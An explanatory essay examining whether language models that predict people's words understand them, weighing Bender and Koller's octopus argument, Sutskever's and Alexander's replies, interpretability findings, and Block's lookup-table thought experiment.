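# Does Predicting What People Say Amount to Understanding Them?

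## The argument and the terms it uses

When people say an old friend can finish their sentences, they mean that she knows them well. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten wrote that someone who knows you really well has "a great mental model of you", and so can predict what you will say next. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also finish sentences, and they learn by doing so on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Many critics say that language models don't know the people whose sentences they finish, however good the predictions become. They think a model has learned which words tend to follow which, while a friend understands what makes a person say them. Others, including people who built these models, reply that beyond a certain accuracy, predicting the words requires understanding what makes people say them.

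### How a model learns to finish sentences

Given the unfinished sentence "I take my coffee without", a language model produces a list of probabilities for the next word. It might assign 0.50 to "milk", 0.45 to "sugar" and 0.05 to everything else combined (the numbers are invented). If an earlier line of the same text reads "I gave up dairy last year", the probability of "milk" might rise to 0.93. In the notation of *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), the model estimates P(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

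In training, the model makes such guesses about existing text and an algorithm corrects them. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If that word was "milk", a probability of 0.50 gives a penalty of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.93 gives about 0.07. The algorithm works out how much each of the model's internal numbers, its weights, contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly. Lecture slides from UT Austin call this blame assignment, repeated for trillions of tokens. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes that the penalty depends in an almost law-like way on the number of weights, the amount of text and the computing power. Everything the model has on people or coffee comes from the text.

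The models of 2026 have been trained to do more than predict text. Kelsey Piper makes this point in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, using GPT-2, an old model that had learned only to predict text. When she typed in "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 didn't answer but continued the sentence with an invented politician who was "the first president ever to resign under fire". In ordinary text, what follows a question is often not its answer.

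Developers therefore add post-training. They train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They collect human ratings of its answers, use the ratings to build an automatic scorer, and train the model further to produce answers that score highly. They also train it on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models of 2026, it credited years of work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment as well as the initial training.

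One of Piper's readers objected that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, and that post-training only shifts the probabilities. The reader is right about the form of the output, since a post-trained model still produces a list of probabilities and picks a token from it. But those probabilities no longer estimate how some text in the training data would continue, because post-training has shifted them towards whatever earned approval or solved the task. "It only predicts text" is therefore a poor description of GPT-6 Astra, though a fair one of GPT-2. The reader also held that nearly all the information in a model comes from the first stage of training, which matters to the question of understanding people because that is when the model learns from the words of millions of them.

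### Four premises

Critics make this argument in many versions. In the 2025 *Atlantic* article that provoked Piper, Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models work by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Applied to understanding people, the argument has four premises.

1. A next-word predictor learns only correlations in past text.
2. Understanding a person requires grasping what makes that person speak and act.
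3. Correlation does not supply this grasp, as failure on a novel utterance shows.
4. People who know someone do have this grasp.

The first three premises imply that a next-word predictor does not understand the people it predicts, however accurate it is. According to the fourth, those people's friends and families do understand them.

A correlation is a pattern in which seeing one thing makes it more or less likely that one will see another, whatever the reason. A novel utterance is something said that does not occur in the text from which the predictor learned. "What makes a person speak and act" covers causes, such as tiredness, and also reasons, meaning whatever the person took to count in favour of saying or doing the thing. (Knowing a cause takes more than knowing a correlation, and less than knowing the mechanism by which the cause works.)

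Suppose the woman who gave up dairy buys coffee at the same place every morning. After a year, the barista almost always predicts "no milk" correctly. The woman's brother predicts it too, but he also knows that she stopped because of how farms treat cows. If someone offers her a leather jacket, her brother has a good idea of what she will say, while the barista has no basis for a prediction. Premises 2 and 3 rest on cases like this one. Critics have built more elaborate cases, including one about an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable.

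*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) expresses the intuition mathematically. In its model of communication, a speaker in a context C intends a meaning M and produces an utterance U. The conditional entropy H(M | U) measures how uncertain the meaning remains for someone who has only the utterance, and the difference H(M) − H(M | U) measures how much the utterance reduces that uncertainty. A collection of text contains the utterances and any context that is itself text, but not the intended meanings or the rest of the situation. "I take my coffee without milk" is compatible with an allergy, a diet, a dislike or a conviction. But the woman may have written about the cows somewhere else, in which case the text does contain her reason, or at least her statement of it. How much stays hidden depends on how much people write about themselves, which can't be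 determined by argument alone.

The premises call for different kinds of support. Premise 1 is about what training produces, so researchers can test it by examining trained models. Premise 2 is about a concept, and one can reject it by offering a better account of understanding. Premise 3 predicts that models will fail on new utterances, so a model that handles them would count against it. Premise 4 is as open to measurement as the others, even though it seems too obvious to need defending. If it were false, the argument would lose its contrast between machine and friend.

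### The case for prediction

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, stated the opposing view in March 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a system that learns to predict people could ever do more than match them. Sutskever answered that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced the token. He granted that the model learns statistics, but argued that compressing those statistics requires finding out what in the world creates them, which in the case of people is their thoughts, feelings and ideas. He said a good enough predictor could even guess what someone wiser than any living person would do, although no such person wrote any of its training data.

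In the coffee sentence, word counts alone get the model to 0.50 for "milk". To lower the penalty further, it needs information about the speakers that separates those who avoid milk from those who avoid sugar. As the model uses up the simple patterns, the remaining gains lie in facts about who is talking and why.

The argument is weakest at the words "well enough". Nothing guarantees that an actual model will reach that level, or that it will do so by way of thoughts and feelings if a shortcut lowers the penalty just as much. Sutskever himself told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". That is already out of date in some areas. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player must explore and solve unfamiliar environments. But those are puzzles, and a model could master them all without knowing why one particular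 woman drinks her coffee black.

Less than two weeks after Sutskever's first interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a person is harder than being one. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Writing the page takes only multiplication, but predicting it means factoring the products, which is far harder for large numbers. Similarly, people make mistakes without effort, but a predictor has to know which mistake is coming. In Yudkowsky's most extreme example, somebody makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind that had read the speaker's entire social media history, heard the first three words and given "mongo" a probability of 20% would have done much more mental work than the speaker did. It would also have predicted a completely novel utterance.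 Yudkowsky made clear that this was a thought experiment, not a claim that models at the time could do this.

Several readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disputed the comparison. One pointed out that being human has no pass mark either, since cleverer people do better at it, so it is unclear what "harder" compares. Others defended a more modest claim, that the training penalty keeps rewarding improvement after a system reaches human level. This claim is difficult to deny, but it describes the task, not how well a given model performs it, and premise 1 is about the model.

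Yudkowsky also says he would find it surprising if these models thought the way humans do, a concession that critics could use. His reason is that an actress who plays a person convincingly will reproduce that person's errors without being prone to them. Even a superb predictor would then know the speaker without thinking as the speaker does. Whether this satisfies premise 2 depends on whether one can understand what moves a person without being moved by similar things.

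In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that critics confuse the task that shaped an AI with what the AI does inside. "Next-token predictor" describes only the task. Evolution shaped human beings for survival and reproduction, yet people adding up numbers aren't thinking about reproduction. The brain's own learning offers a closer parallel. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. The best way to predict what a tiger will do is to know things about tigers, so a brain that trains on prediction ends up with a model of the world. Alexander infers that if humans can really think even though prediction shaped their brains, being shaped by prediction cannot show that an AI doesn't think.

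He adds an example of a mechanism inside a language model that nobody could have inferred from the term "next-token prediction". Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally next-token prediction. They found that Claude represents the character count as a position on a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares it with the line length by a kind of rotation.

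Alexander's reply shows that "nothing inside but word statistics" does not follow from "trained to predict words", so anyone who holds premise 1 needs evidence from the models themselves. The reply does not show that a language model contains anything like a model of a person. Alexander calls the parallel with the brain close but not exact. One difference that matters here is that a child can poke things and watch what happens, while a model in its first stage of training only reads.

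### Prediction, internal model, understanding

Much of the quarrel comes from running together three questions:

- Does the system predict well what a person will say or do?
- Does it have an internal model of the person, that is, a structure inside it that stands for the person and that it uses in its predictions?
- Does it understand the person in any further sense?

Counting correct predictions on new cases answers the question about prediction, though even this is disputed. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models have no prediction of what a person will say in reply. Patel objected that one can ask them for one. Sutton answered that a model would respond to the question, but nothing the person then said would surprise it. Sutton's claim fits a model in use, whose weights normally stay fixed during a conversation. It fits a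 model in training less well, because the training text is full of dialogue and training adjusts the weights after every poor guess at a reply.

Accurate prediction is only indirect evidence that a system has an internal model, so researchers have to examine the system's internals to check for one. Any further sense of understanding has to be defined before anyone can look for it. Sutskever and Harper both skip a step: Sutskever goes from good prediction to an internal model and calls the result understanding, while Harper goes straight from the training task to denying understanding. None of the four premises depends on whether the system is conscious.

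### Two accounts on which a model could qualify

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. It distinguishes three tiers of understanding, each of which requires a particular kind of structure inside the model.

Conceptual understanding requires a single internal "feature" that connects the many ways a thing can appear. Researchers found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge, which shows that the feature affected what the model wrote.

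State-of-the-world understanding requires that the links between features match the facts and, in the stronger version, stay accurate as the facts change. The main evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being shown the board or the rules. It predicted legal moves even in lines of play that the researchers had held back from training, about a quarter of all possible lines. A separate program could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different position, the model switched to predicting moves that were legal only in the altered position.

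Principled understanding requires replacing memorised cases with a compact procedure. A small network trained to add on a "clock" of 113 numbers at first memorised its examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%, and researchers found that it now represented the numbers as rotations of a circle.

To meet the tiers in the case of the coffee drinker, a model would need a feature that represents her under all her names and descriptions, up-to-date facts about her, and something like the rule "avoids what harms animals", from which her answer about the leather jacket follows. Beckmann and Queloz also warn that language models are a "motley mix", in which good procedures run alongside memorised fragments and crude rules of thumb that sometimes override them. One model had a working circuit for judging whether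 an argument is logically valid, but it accepted valid arguments less often when their premises sounded absurd. A correct prediction in any such test therefore does not show which mechanism produced it.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a deliberately thin account of understanding, so that it can apply to people, machines and organisations alike. A system understands some property of a target if it meets four conditions. First, it contains an adequate model of the relevant part of the target. Second, that model tracks the property without memorising it. Third, stable "bridge principles" connect the model's terms to the target, as a fixed code connects each move token to a square on the Othello board. Fourth, the system itself can use the model to derive roughly correct predictions.

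The argument depends mostly on the ban on memorising, which Freeborn makes precise using compression. If L stands for length in bits, a hypothesis H about data D captures a pattern only when L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D). That is, the rule plus whatever it leaves unexplained must be shorter than a plain list of the data. "No animal products, except her grandmother's cheesecake" is shorter than a list of everything the woman has ever ordered. Compression is not enough, because a system can also compress accidents of its sample. Its predictions must also stay stable when irrelevant details change, such as the wording of a question.

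Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often do understand by these standards, but in a fractured way, because they capture patches of real regularity that no small set of principles unites. Freeborn leaves language models for later work, which would have to ask whether they understand language and then whether that gives them any understanding of the world. Freeborn also doubts that human understanding is much more unified. A physicist who catches a ball relies on a tacit patchwork of regularities and solves no equations. If people know their friends in a similar way, the understanding attributed to them in premise 4 amounts to less than it seems to.

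Neither account shows outright that predicting people amounts to understanding them. Freeborn mentions a stronger, causal kind of understanding, which would require a system to predict what happens when someone intervenes, but does not develop it. A model could thus satisfy all four conditions for the woman's orders at the café without grasping what makes her place them, and premise 2 requires that grasp.

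## The octopus on the cable and the message it has never seen

Critics who hold premise 3 often cite a story about an octopus. The premise is that correlation gives no grasp of what makes people speak, and that a novel utterance will expose this. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller told the story to fellow researchers who had begun to write that language models "understand" text. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Bender had first told it about a dolphin, but Koller preferred an octopus because its surroundings have much less in common with people's.

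### Two islanders and an eavesdropper

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands. They type messages to each other over an underwater cable, using telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict with great accuracy how B will answer A. It also notices that some words turn up in similar contexts, and perhaps treats them as interchangeable. But if someone laid a coconut and a mango in front of it, it couldn't tell which one the word "coconut" refers to.

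O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. As long as A chats about her day, O's replies are good enough, because such talk is mostly social and they only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks how B got on with it. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it remembers that B used to answer messages about ropes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that she would then have supplied all the meaning herself, by assuming that B wrote the words and meant something by them.

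Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller say O would give itself away at this point, unless the bear ate A before she noticed.

Their definitions affect what the story can prove. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. To understand is to retrieve i given e. The listener does this by combining the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever people use it, with knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. "Open the window!" has one conventional meaning, but the speaker may want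 fresh air or may want to let a wasp out. On this definition, understanding a sentence involves some understanding of the person who says it.

### The step that needs a new message

Bender and Koller make a claim about learning and a claim about behaviour. The claim about learning follows from the definitions. If meaning connects form to something outside language, and O receives only form, then O's data lack the signal it would need to learn the connection. This would hold even if O fooled A forever, and it doesn't depend on any novel message.

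Bender and Koller claim that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". This claim about behaviour differs from that of the philosopher John Searle, whose 1980 Chinese Room argument they cite as a forerunner. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following a rulebook, and denied that the man understood any Chinese. Bender and Koller predict that the system's answers will go wrong. They concede that O can handle the usual chatter, so the failure has to come from a message unlike any that O has overheard.

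Bender and Koller argue that O couldn't simply listen until it had heard everything. People constantly form new communicative intents about their changing lives, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This argument assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorise. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which stores an answer for every possible conversation, does only memorise. But the small network that learned to add on a clock of 113 numbers stopped relying on memorised sums and got new ones right. Whether a text predictor can do something similar for messages about bears is an empirical question that the definitions of form and meaning don't settle.

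### Three ways for a message to be new

The idea that new messages separate minds from machines is much older than the octopus. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes granted that someone might build a machine that utters words, even words that fit what is done to it, such as a cry when it is touched. But he denied that it could arrange words differently to answer the meaning of whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest people can. Noam Chomsky took up the point in the twentieth century, observing that ordinary speakers constantly produce and understand sentences they have never heard before, and that these sentences suit the occasion without being determined by it.

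The ability Descartes and Chomsky describe covers at least three things. A person can say a new sentence about a familiar subject, respond to a new situation, or act out of character, perhaps in ordinary words.

A table of word frequencies already fails on new sentences about familiar subjects. Bender (2023), in *ChatGP-why*, explains that the earliest language models were such tables. One common version estimates the probability of a word from the two words before it:

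P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / count(w₁ w₂)

In the sentence "My aunt drinks cocoa without marshmallows," the last three words may never occur together in the text. If so, the table gives "marshmallows" a probability of zero, and the whole sentence gets zero too, because its probability is the product of its words' probabilities. More text doesn't help enough, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences and more than 300 billion trillion five-word sequences. Giving every unseen sequence the same small probability removes the zeros, but then "cocoa without Tuesday" scores as high as "cocoa without marshmallows".

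A neural language model represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. What the model learns from sentences about coffee and milk therefore affects its predictions about cocoa and marshmallows. Chomsky underestimated this kind of generalisation. In 1957 he offered "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order, and argued that any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from English, since neither had occurred before. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira used newspaper text to train a simple model that learned to group words into classes. It gave Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one. Bender and Koller's octopus can also generalise this way, as when it treats mangos like coconuts, so their argument doesn't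 rest on new sentences alone.

The catapult and the bear are new situations. Advising A requires knowing that sticks are stiff, that rope can bind them together and that a bear is stronger than a person, and combining these facts for a purpose. A predictor trained on separate texts about sticks, rope and bears might manage this, but one trained only on a bear-safety leaflet might repeat it and look equally competent. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing a detail so that the stock answer becomes wrong, as they do with stories about people who hold false beliefs.

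A better record of a person's habits makes predictions worse when that person acts out of character. The more often a predictor has recorded a woman ordering mineral water, the lower the probability it will give to her ordering whisky.

### "Order me a double"

Suppose Ruth never drinks alcohol. One evening she texts her friend Sam, who is waiting for her at a bar, "order me a double". Sam did not expect this message, but he knows that she lost her job that afternoon, so he understands at once that she wants a double whisky. If he had not known, he would have thought she meant a double espresso, which she sometimes has in the evening.

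Invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose each of the two wishes leads Ruth to type exactly these words one time in ten, and nothing else does.

| | Sam doesn't know the news | Sam knows the news |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ruth wants whisky | 0.01% | 10% |
| Chance that Ruth wants a double espresso | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that she sends this message | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Chance that she means whisky, once she has sent it | 1% | 91% |

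In symbols, with c for what Sam knows, the chance of the message is a sum over the possible intents:

P(e | c) = Σᵢ P(e | i, c) · P(i | c)

The chance of one particular intent, once the message has arrived, is that intent's share of the sum:

P(i | e, c) = P(e | i, c) · P(i | c) / P(e | c)

Even with the news, the probability that Sam would receive this message was only about one in ninety, yet once it arrives he is 91% confident in his interpretation. Predicting an utterance and interpreting it afterwards are therefore different tests. The barista from the coffee example is the opposite case, because he predicts "no milk" almost perfectly but has no idea why the customer says it.

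Bender and Koller themselves define understanding as interpretation, in which the listener starts from the expression e and looks for the speaker's intent i. In an example they borrow from the psychologist Herbert Clark, a photographer asks somebody to "do a Napoleon" for the camera. Hardly anyone would predict the phrase, but most people who hear it put a hand inside their jacket. If failing to predict an utterance showed a lack of understanding, nobody would understand anything surprising. Premise 3 is plausible only if "failure on a novel utterance" means failure to work out what the speaker wanted.

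Next-word training scores a model on the sum P(e | c), and different sets of intents can add up to the same sum. Training still rewards interpretation, because how well a model interprets one message affects how well it predicts the next. After "order me a double", Sam might write "Oh Ruth. Whisky?" or "Won't that keep you awake?", and a model can't predict which without in effect deciding what Ruth meant.

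A leading chatbot of 2026 will interpret Ruth's request as Sam does if the chat contains her message about her job and the fact that she doesn't drink. If she told Sam the news by phone, a model that sees only the chat will probably guess espresso, but so will a friend who hasn't heard the news. The model then lacks information, which is different from being unable to use it.

It is less clear what the model relies on when it interprets Ruth correctly. Many novels and films show abstainers reaching for a drink after bad news, so the model may be relying on that familiar scene rather than on anything about Ruth in particular. Sam may be doing the same. One could test this by adding a fact that doesn't fit the scene, such as that Ruth has always responded to bad news by working through the night on coffee. Espresso would then be the better reading again, and a person or model that is attending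 to Ruth should switch to it.

### What became of the bear and the sum

Bender and Koller tested their emergency on GPT-2, then a leading language model. When they entered A's plea that a bear was chasing her and she had only some sticks, GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then rewrote the plea as a story in which a survivalist is about to give advice, and printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. In another, he recommended placing the sticks over one's head, after which "your heart will stop and you will not feel fear."

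Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only to predict text.

The claim about the sum proved wrong within months. The 2020 essay *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave similar prompts to GPT-3, which was larger than GPT-2 but still trained only to predict text. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some further prompting, produced reasonable advice about the bear. In 2026 leading models can do both tasks easily, and language models have solved open mathematical problems, including one posed by Paul Erdős. They can also explain that the bear question should specify the kind of bear, because American safety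 advice is to fight back against a black bear but to play dead when a grizzly attacks in self-defence.

*To Dissect an Octopus* argues that GPT-2's failures and GPT-3's success both showed less than they seemed to. GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, on which a cry for help may well lead into a villain's threat, whereas O had practised exactly the task it faced, saying what B would say. Branwen had to craft his prompts for GPT-3 carefully, and bear advice almost certainly appeared in the training text, so GPT-3 may have recalled it without working anything out. The essay adds that Bender and Koller used the bear only as an illustration. They predicted that some test would expose a lack of understanding, but never said that handling this one emergency would prove understanding. A prediction that some unspecified test will eventually expose that lack is hard to refute, and for the same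 reason it gives premise 3 little support.

Most models of 2026 are not pure language models in Bender and Koller's sense, because they have gone through post-training and many also learn from images. Bender and Koller say their argument doesn't cover systems whose training data go beyond form. A defender can therefore say that today's models succeed because developers have supplied what O lacked. This defence preserves the argument about O, but anyone who accepts it can no longer use O to show that current chatbots understand nothing.

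It is also doubtful that ordinary text is ever "only form". Bender and Koller imagine another model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program run, and must then say what a program will output. They call the test ridiculous, since the data contain no outputs. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, lines in which programmers state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller answered that a learner would need its developer's help to recognise such lines. *To Dissect an Octopus* argues that the model needs no such help, because predicting what follows "assertEquals(f(x)," means working out f(x). People's writing about themselves can similarly pair an action with the reason for it, as in "I left early because my ex walked in". A model that can predict the second half of such sentences has learned something about why people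 leave early.

### How much did the octopus hear?

On the forum LessWrong, readers have argued about whether later models refuted the paper. One commenter held that Bender and Koller had made many testable claims and that practically all of them had quickly turned out false. He cited systems that connect a text-trained model to images or to a robot with little extra training, which suggests that the model had already learned a good deal about visible things from text. He also cited a chess program that learned to play well from ten million human games in which the chess engine Stockfish had rated moves as good or bad.

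Another commenter accepted only the failure about "three plus five". This commenter took O to have overheard only trivial notes between two people. The commenter argued that such an octopus couldn't advise on catapults or bears, and that nobody has shown otherwise, because every successful model trained on far more varied text. The commenter added that human children wouldn't generalise from such notes either. The first commenter replied that the paper never says O heard *only* trivial notes.

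The paper partly supports each of them. Bender and Koller write that A and B spent much of their time on trivial notes, but also that O can listen for as long as it wants, and that the amount of form "is not relevant to our point". But more text is not necessarily more varied. As one commenter put it, a model will learn more from an encyclopaedia than from a dictionary of the same length, and two islanders could chat for a thousand years without mentioning a bear.

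Neither reading gives premise 3 much support. If O heard only small talk, it fails because it knows nothing about bears, and its failure is weak evidence about a model that has read thousands of accounts of bear attacks. The other reading is that O stands for such a model. Guerzhoy (2024) takes the argument to imply this in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, where he lists GPT-4 and Claude 3 among its targets. On this reading, such models should fail with the bear as O does, but they don't. The claim about learning holds on both readings because it doesn't depend on O's replies.

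### Can text show what words refer to?

In 2023 the computer scientist Anders Søgaard directly challenged the claim about learning. He accepts that understanding a word requires a link to what it refers to, but argues that text alone can probably supply that link. People everywhere talk about roughly the same world, so the pattern of similarities among their words resembles the pattern among the things those words refer to. Suppose "lemon" is close to "lime" and far from "lorry" in a language model, and pictures of lemons, limes and lorries are arranged similarly in an image model. One can then try to align the two patterns to find which word goes with which picture.

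He tested this with BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia, and an image-recognition network trained separately on photographs. From a few pairs of images and words, he computed a single linear transformation Ω that mapped the image vectors as close as possible to the word vectors. He then applied Ω to new images and looked for the nearest words among 79,059 candidates. The correct word was among the nearest hundred in 68% of cases, compared with about 0.13% by chance. Larger language models did better. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) continues this line of work and reports that word vectors can be mapped onto image vectors precisely enough to retrieve visual concepts from text alone.

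Søgaard's experiment needed some matched pairs, and finding a neighbourhood of a hundred words is not the same as finding a single referent. So it shows that a little contact with the world helps a great deal, but not that contact is unnecessary. *To Dissect an Octopus* reaches a similar result with a sequel to the story. O has learned from the cable where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and strong to pale, but not what any of these terms refers to. It then swims ashore, and A shows it examples of the extremes. O can immediately pick out lavender without ever having been shown anything lavender. The essay concludes that O learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. Bender, in the conference chat that the essay quotes, agreed that with "a toe hold somewhere" the structure of language could take a learner a long way.

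Philosophers also dispute whether shared structure is enough for a system to represent the world. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the octopus story is most forceful for those who assume that a system can represent a thing only through causal or informational contact with it. Those who think shared structure can be enough have less reason to share the intuition. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) instead questions whether "understanding language" names a single ability. It grants that no language model can by itself carry out an instruction in the physical world, but holds that one could in principle master language much as a human speaker does.

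Søgaard also objects that the catapult and the bear test experience more than language. Plenty of fluent English speakers couldn't improve a coconut catapult. Conversely, people know about fighting orcs from stories, not experience, and a model can learn about it from text too. When he asked a small version of BERT what one must fight orcs with, its top suggestions included a sword, a spear and a bow.

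All of this is about what words refer to, and knowing what "whisky" refers to doesn't tell anyone why Ruth wants one. Bender now puts more weight on that gap between a sentence and its speaker. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a February lecture, Bender (2026) repeats that a learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form, and adds that "the meaning is not in the text". Readers use grammar and vocabulary to get from the text to a conventional meaning, common sense to work out what the speaker is committed to, and then further reasoning to draw consequences. In her example, A wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. When A concludes that B thinks she should take the umbrella, B answers that he didn't say that.

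The example shows that a sentence alone doesn't settle what its speaker thinks. It is weaker as an argument against language models, because A infers what B thinks from her question, his answer and common knowledge about rain, all of which are also available to a model that reads the exchange. And even though A speaks B's language and has stood in the rain, she still attributes to him an opinion that he won't admit to.

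## A table of every conversation and a physicist from Mars

Bender and Koller expected their octopus to eventually reveal that it didn't understand. Suppose instead that a machine could predict everything a certain person would say, in any conversation. Premise 3 would lose its evidence, because the machine would never fail on a novel utterance. But thought experiments that two philosophers published in 1981 suggest that the machine might still not understand the person. Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every answer in a list, and Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who calculate what people will do from physics alone, without noticing that anyone believes or wants anything.

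### An hour with Aunt Bertha

In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test gave rise to the view that intelligence is simply the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that has this ability but, he argues, no intelligence.

The conversation lasts an hour, and a person can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A vast team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one speaker's replies are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers give that speaker a definite personality, such as that of Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When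 the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence.

So far the machine only talks as someone like Bertha might. Block adds that the programmers could use a psychological or physiological theory of Bertha to work out exactly what she would say, which would make the machine a perfect predictor of her.

Block concludes that a machine that answers from the table has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it prints is one that a programmer thought of and put in the list. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know his method. Block accepts that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own rather than its builders', even if it didn't work as a human being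 does. He says the table would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as elementary.

He infers that behaviour alone can't show whether a system is intelligent, because intelligence depends partly on the process that produces the behaviour. The same applies to understanding a person. The table and Bertha's nephew might predict exactly the same words for an hour, but they would do so in different ways. The nephew knows about her bad hip and her quarrel with the neighbours. The table contains many sentences in which she mentions them, but no part of it stands for the hip or the quarrel.

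In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) doubts that Block's table is obviously no more intelligent than a toaster. Suppose someone had written a program that fully simulated Bertha's mind. One could mechanically convert it into a faster program by computing its replies to every possible input in advance and storing them. This would produce Block's table without anyone having to invent the replies. McDermott argues that whatever mental states one grants to the original program, one should also grant to the faster version, so the table might be intelligent after all. That is hard to accept if understanding depends on how a system processes its input, since the conversion removes nearly all of that processing. But even if McDermott is right, his defence depends on where the table's entries came from, which a judge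 couldn't learn from the replies.

### More entries than atoms

Block's table could not actually exist. Suppose ten different words could sensibly come next at every point in a conversation. There would then be 100 possible two-word conversations, 1,000 three-word conversations, and 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words, each about half a minute of speech. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if every atom could store a whole entry, a table of the 100-word conversations would need the atoms of 10²⁰ universes.

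Block knew this, and roughly estimated that an hour of typing allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He pointed out that the machine could store just one reply to each remark, so the number of entries would depend only on what the judge might say, but the table would still be too large. McDermott estimated that a judge limited to 500 characters of mostly common words could choose from more than 10³⁶⁷ remarks in a single turn.

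In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006) calculated how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. He started from an estimate that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits of information, and rounded it up to 10²⁰⁰. English carries about five bits per word, as if there were 32 equally likely words at each point. On these figures, the table could cover about 140 words of conversation, less than a minute of talk.

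Shieber (2014) repeated the calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* with a different estimate of storage, and found that a table the size of the universe could hold about 37 seconds of conversation. But an answer stored at the edge of such a table would take billions of years to reach the judge. If signals have to arrive while the conversation is still going on, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A bigger universe would raise the limit only slightly, because each extra second of conversation multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000.

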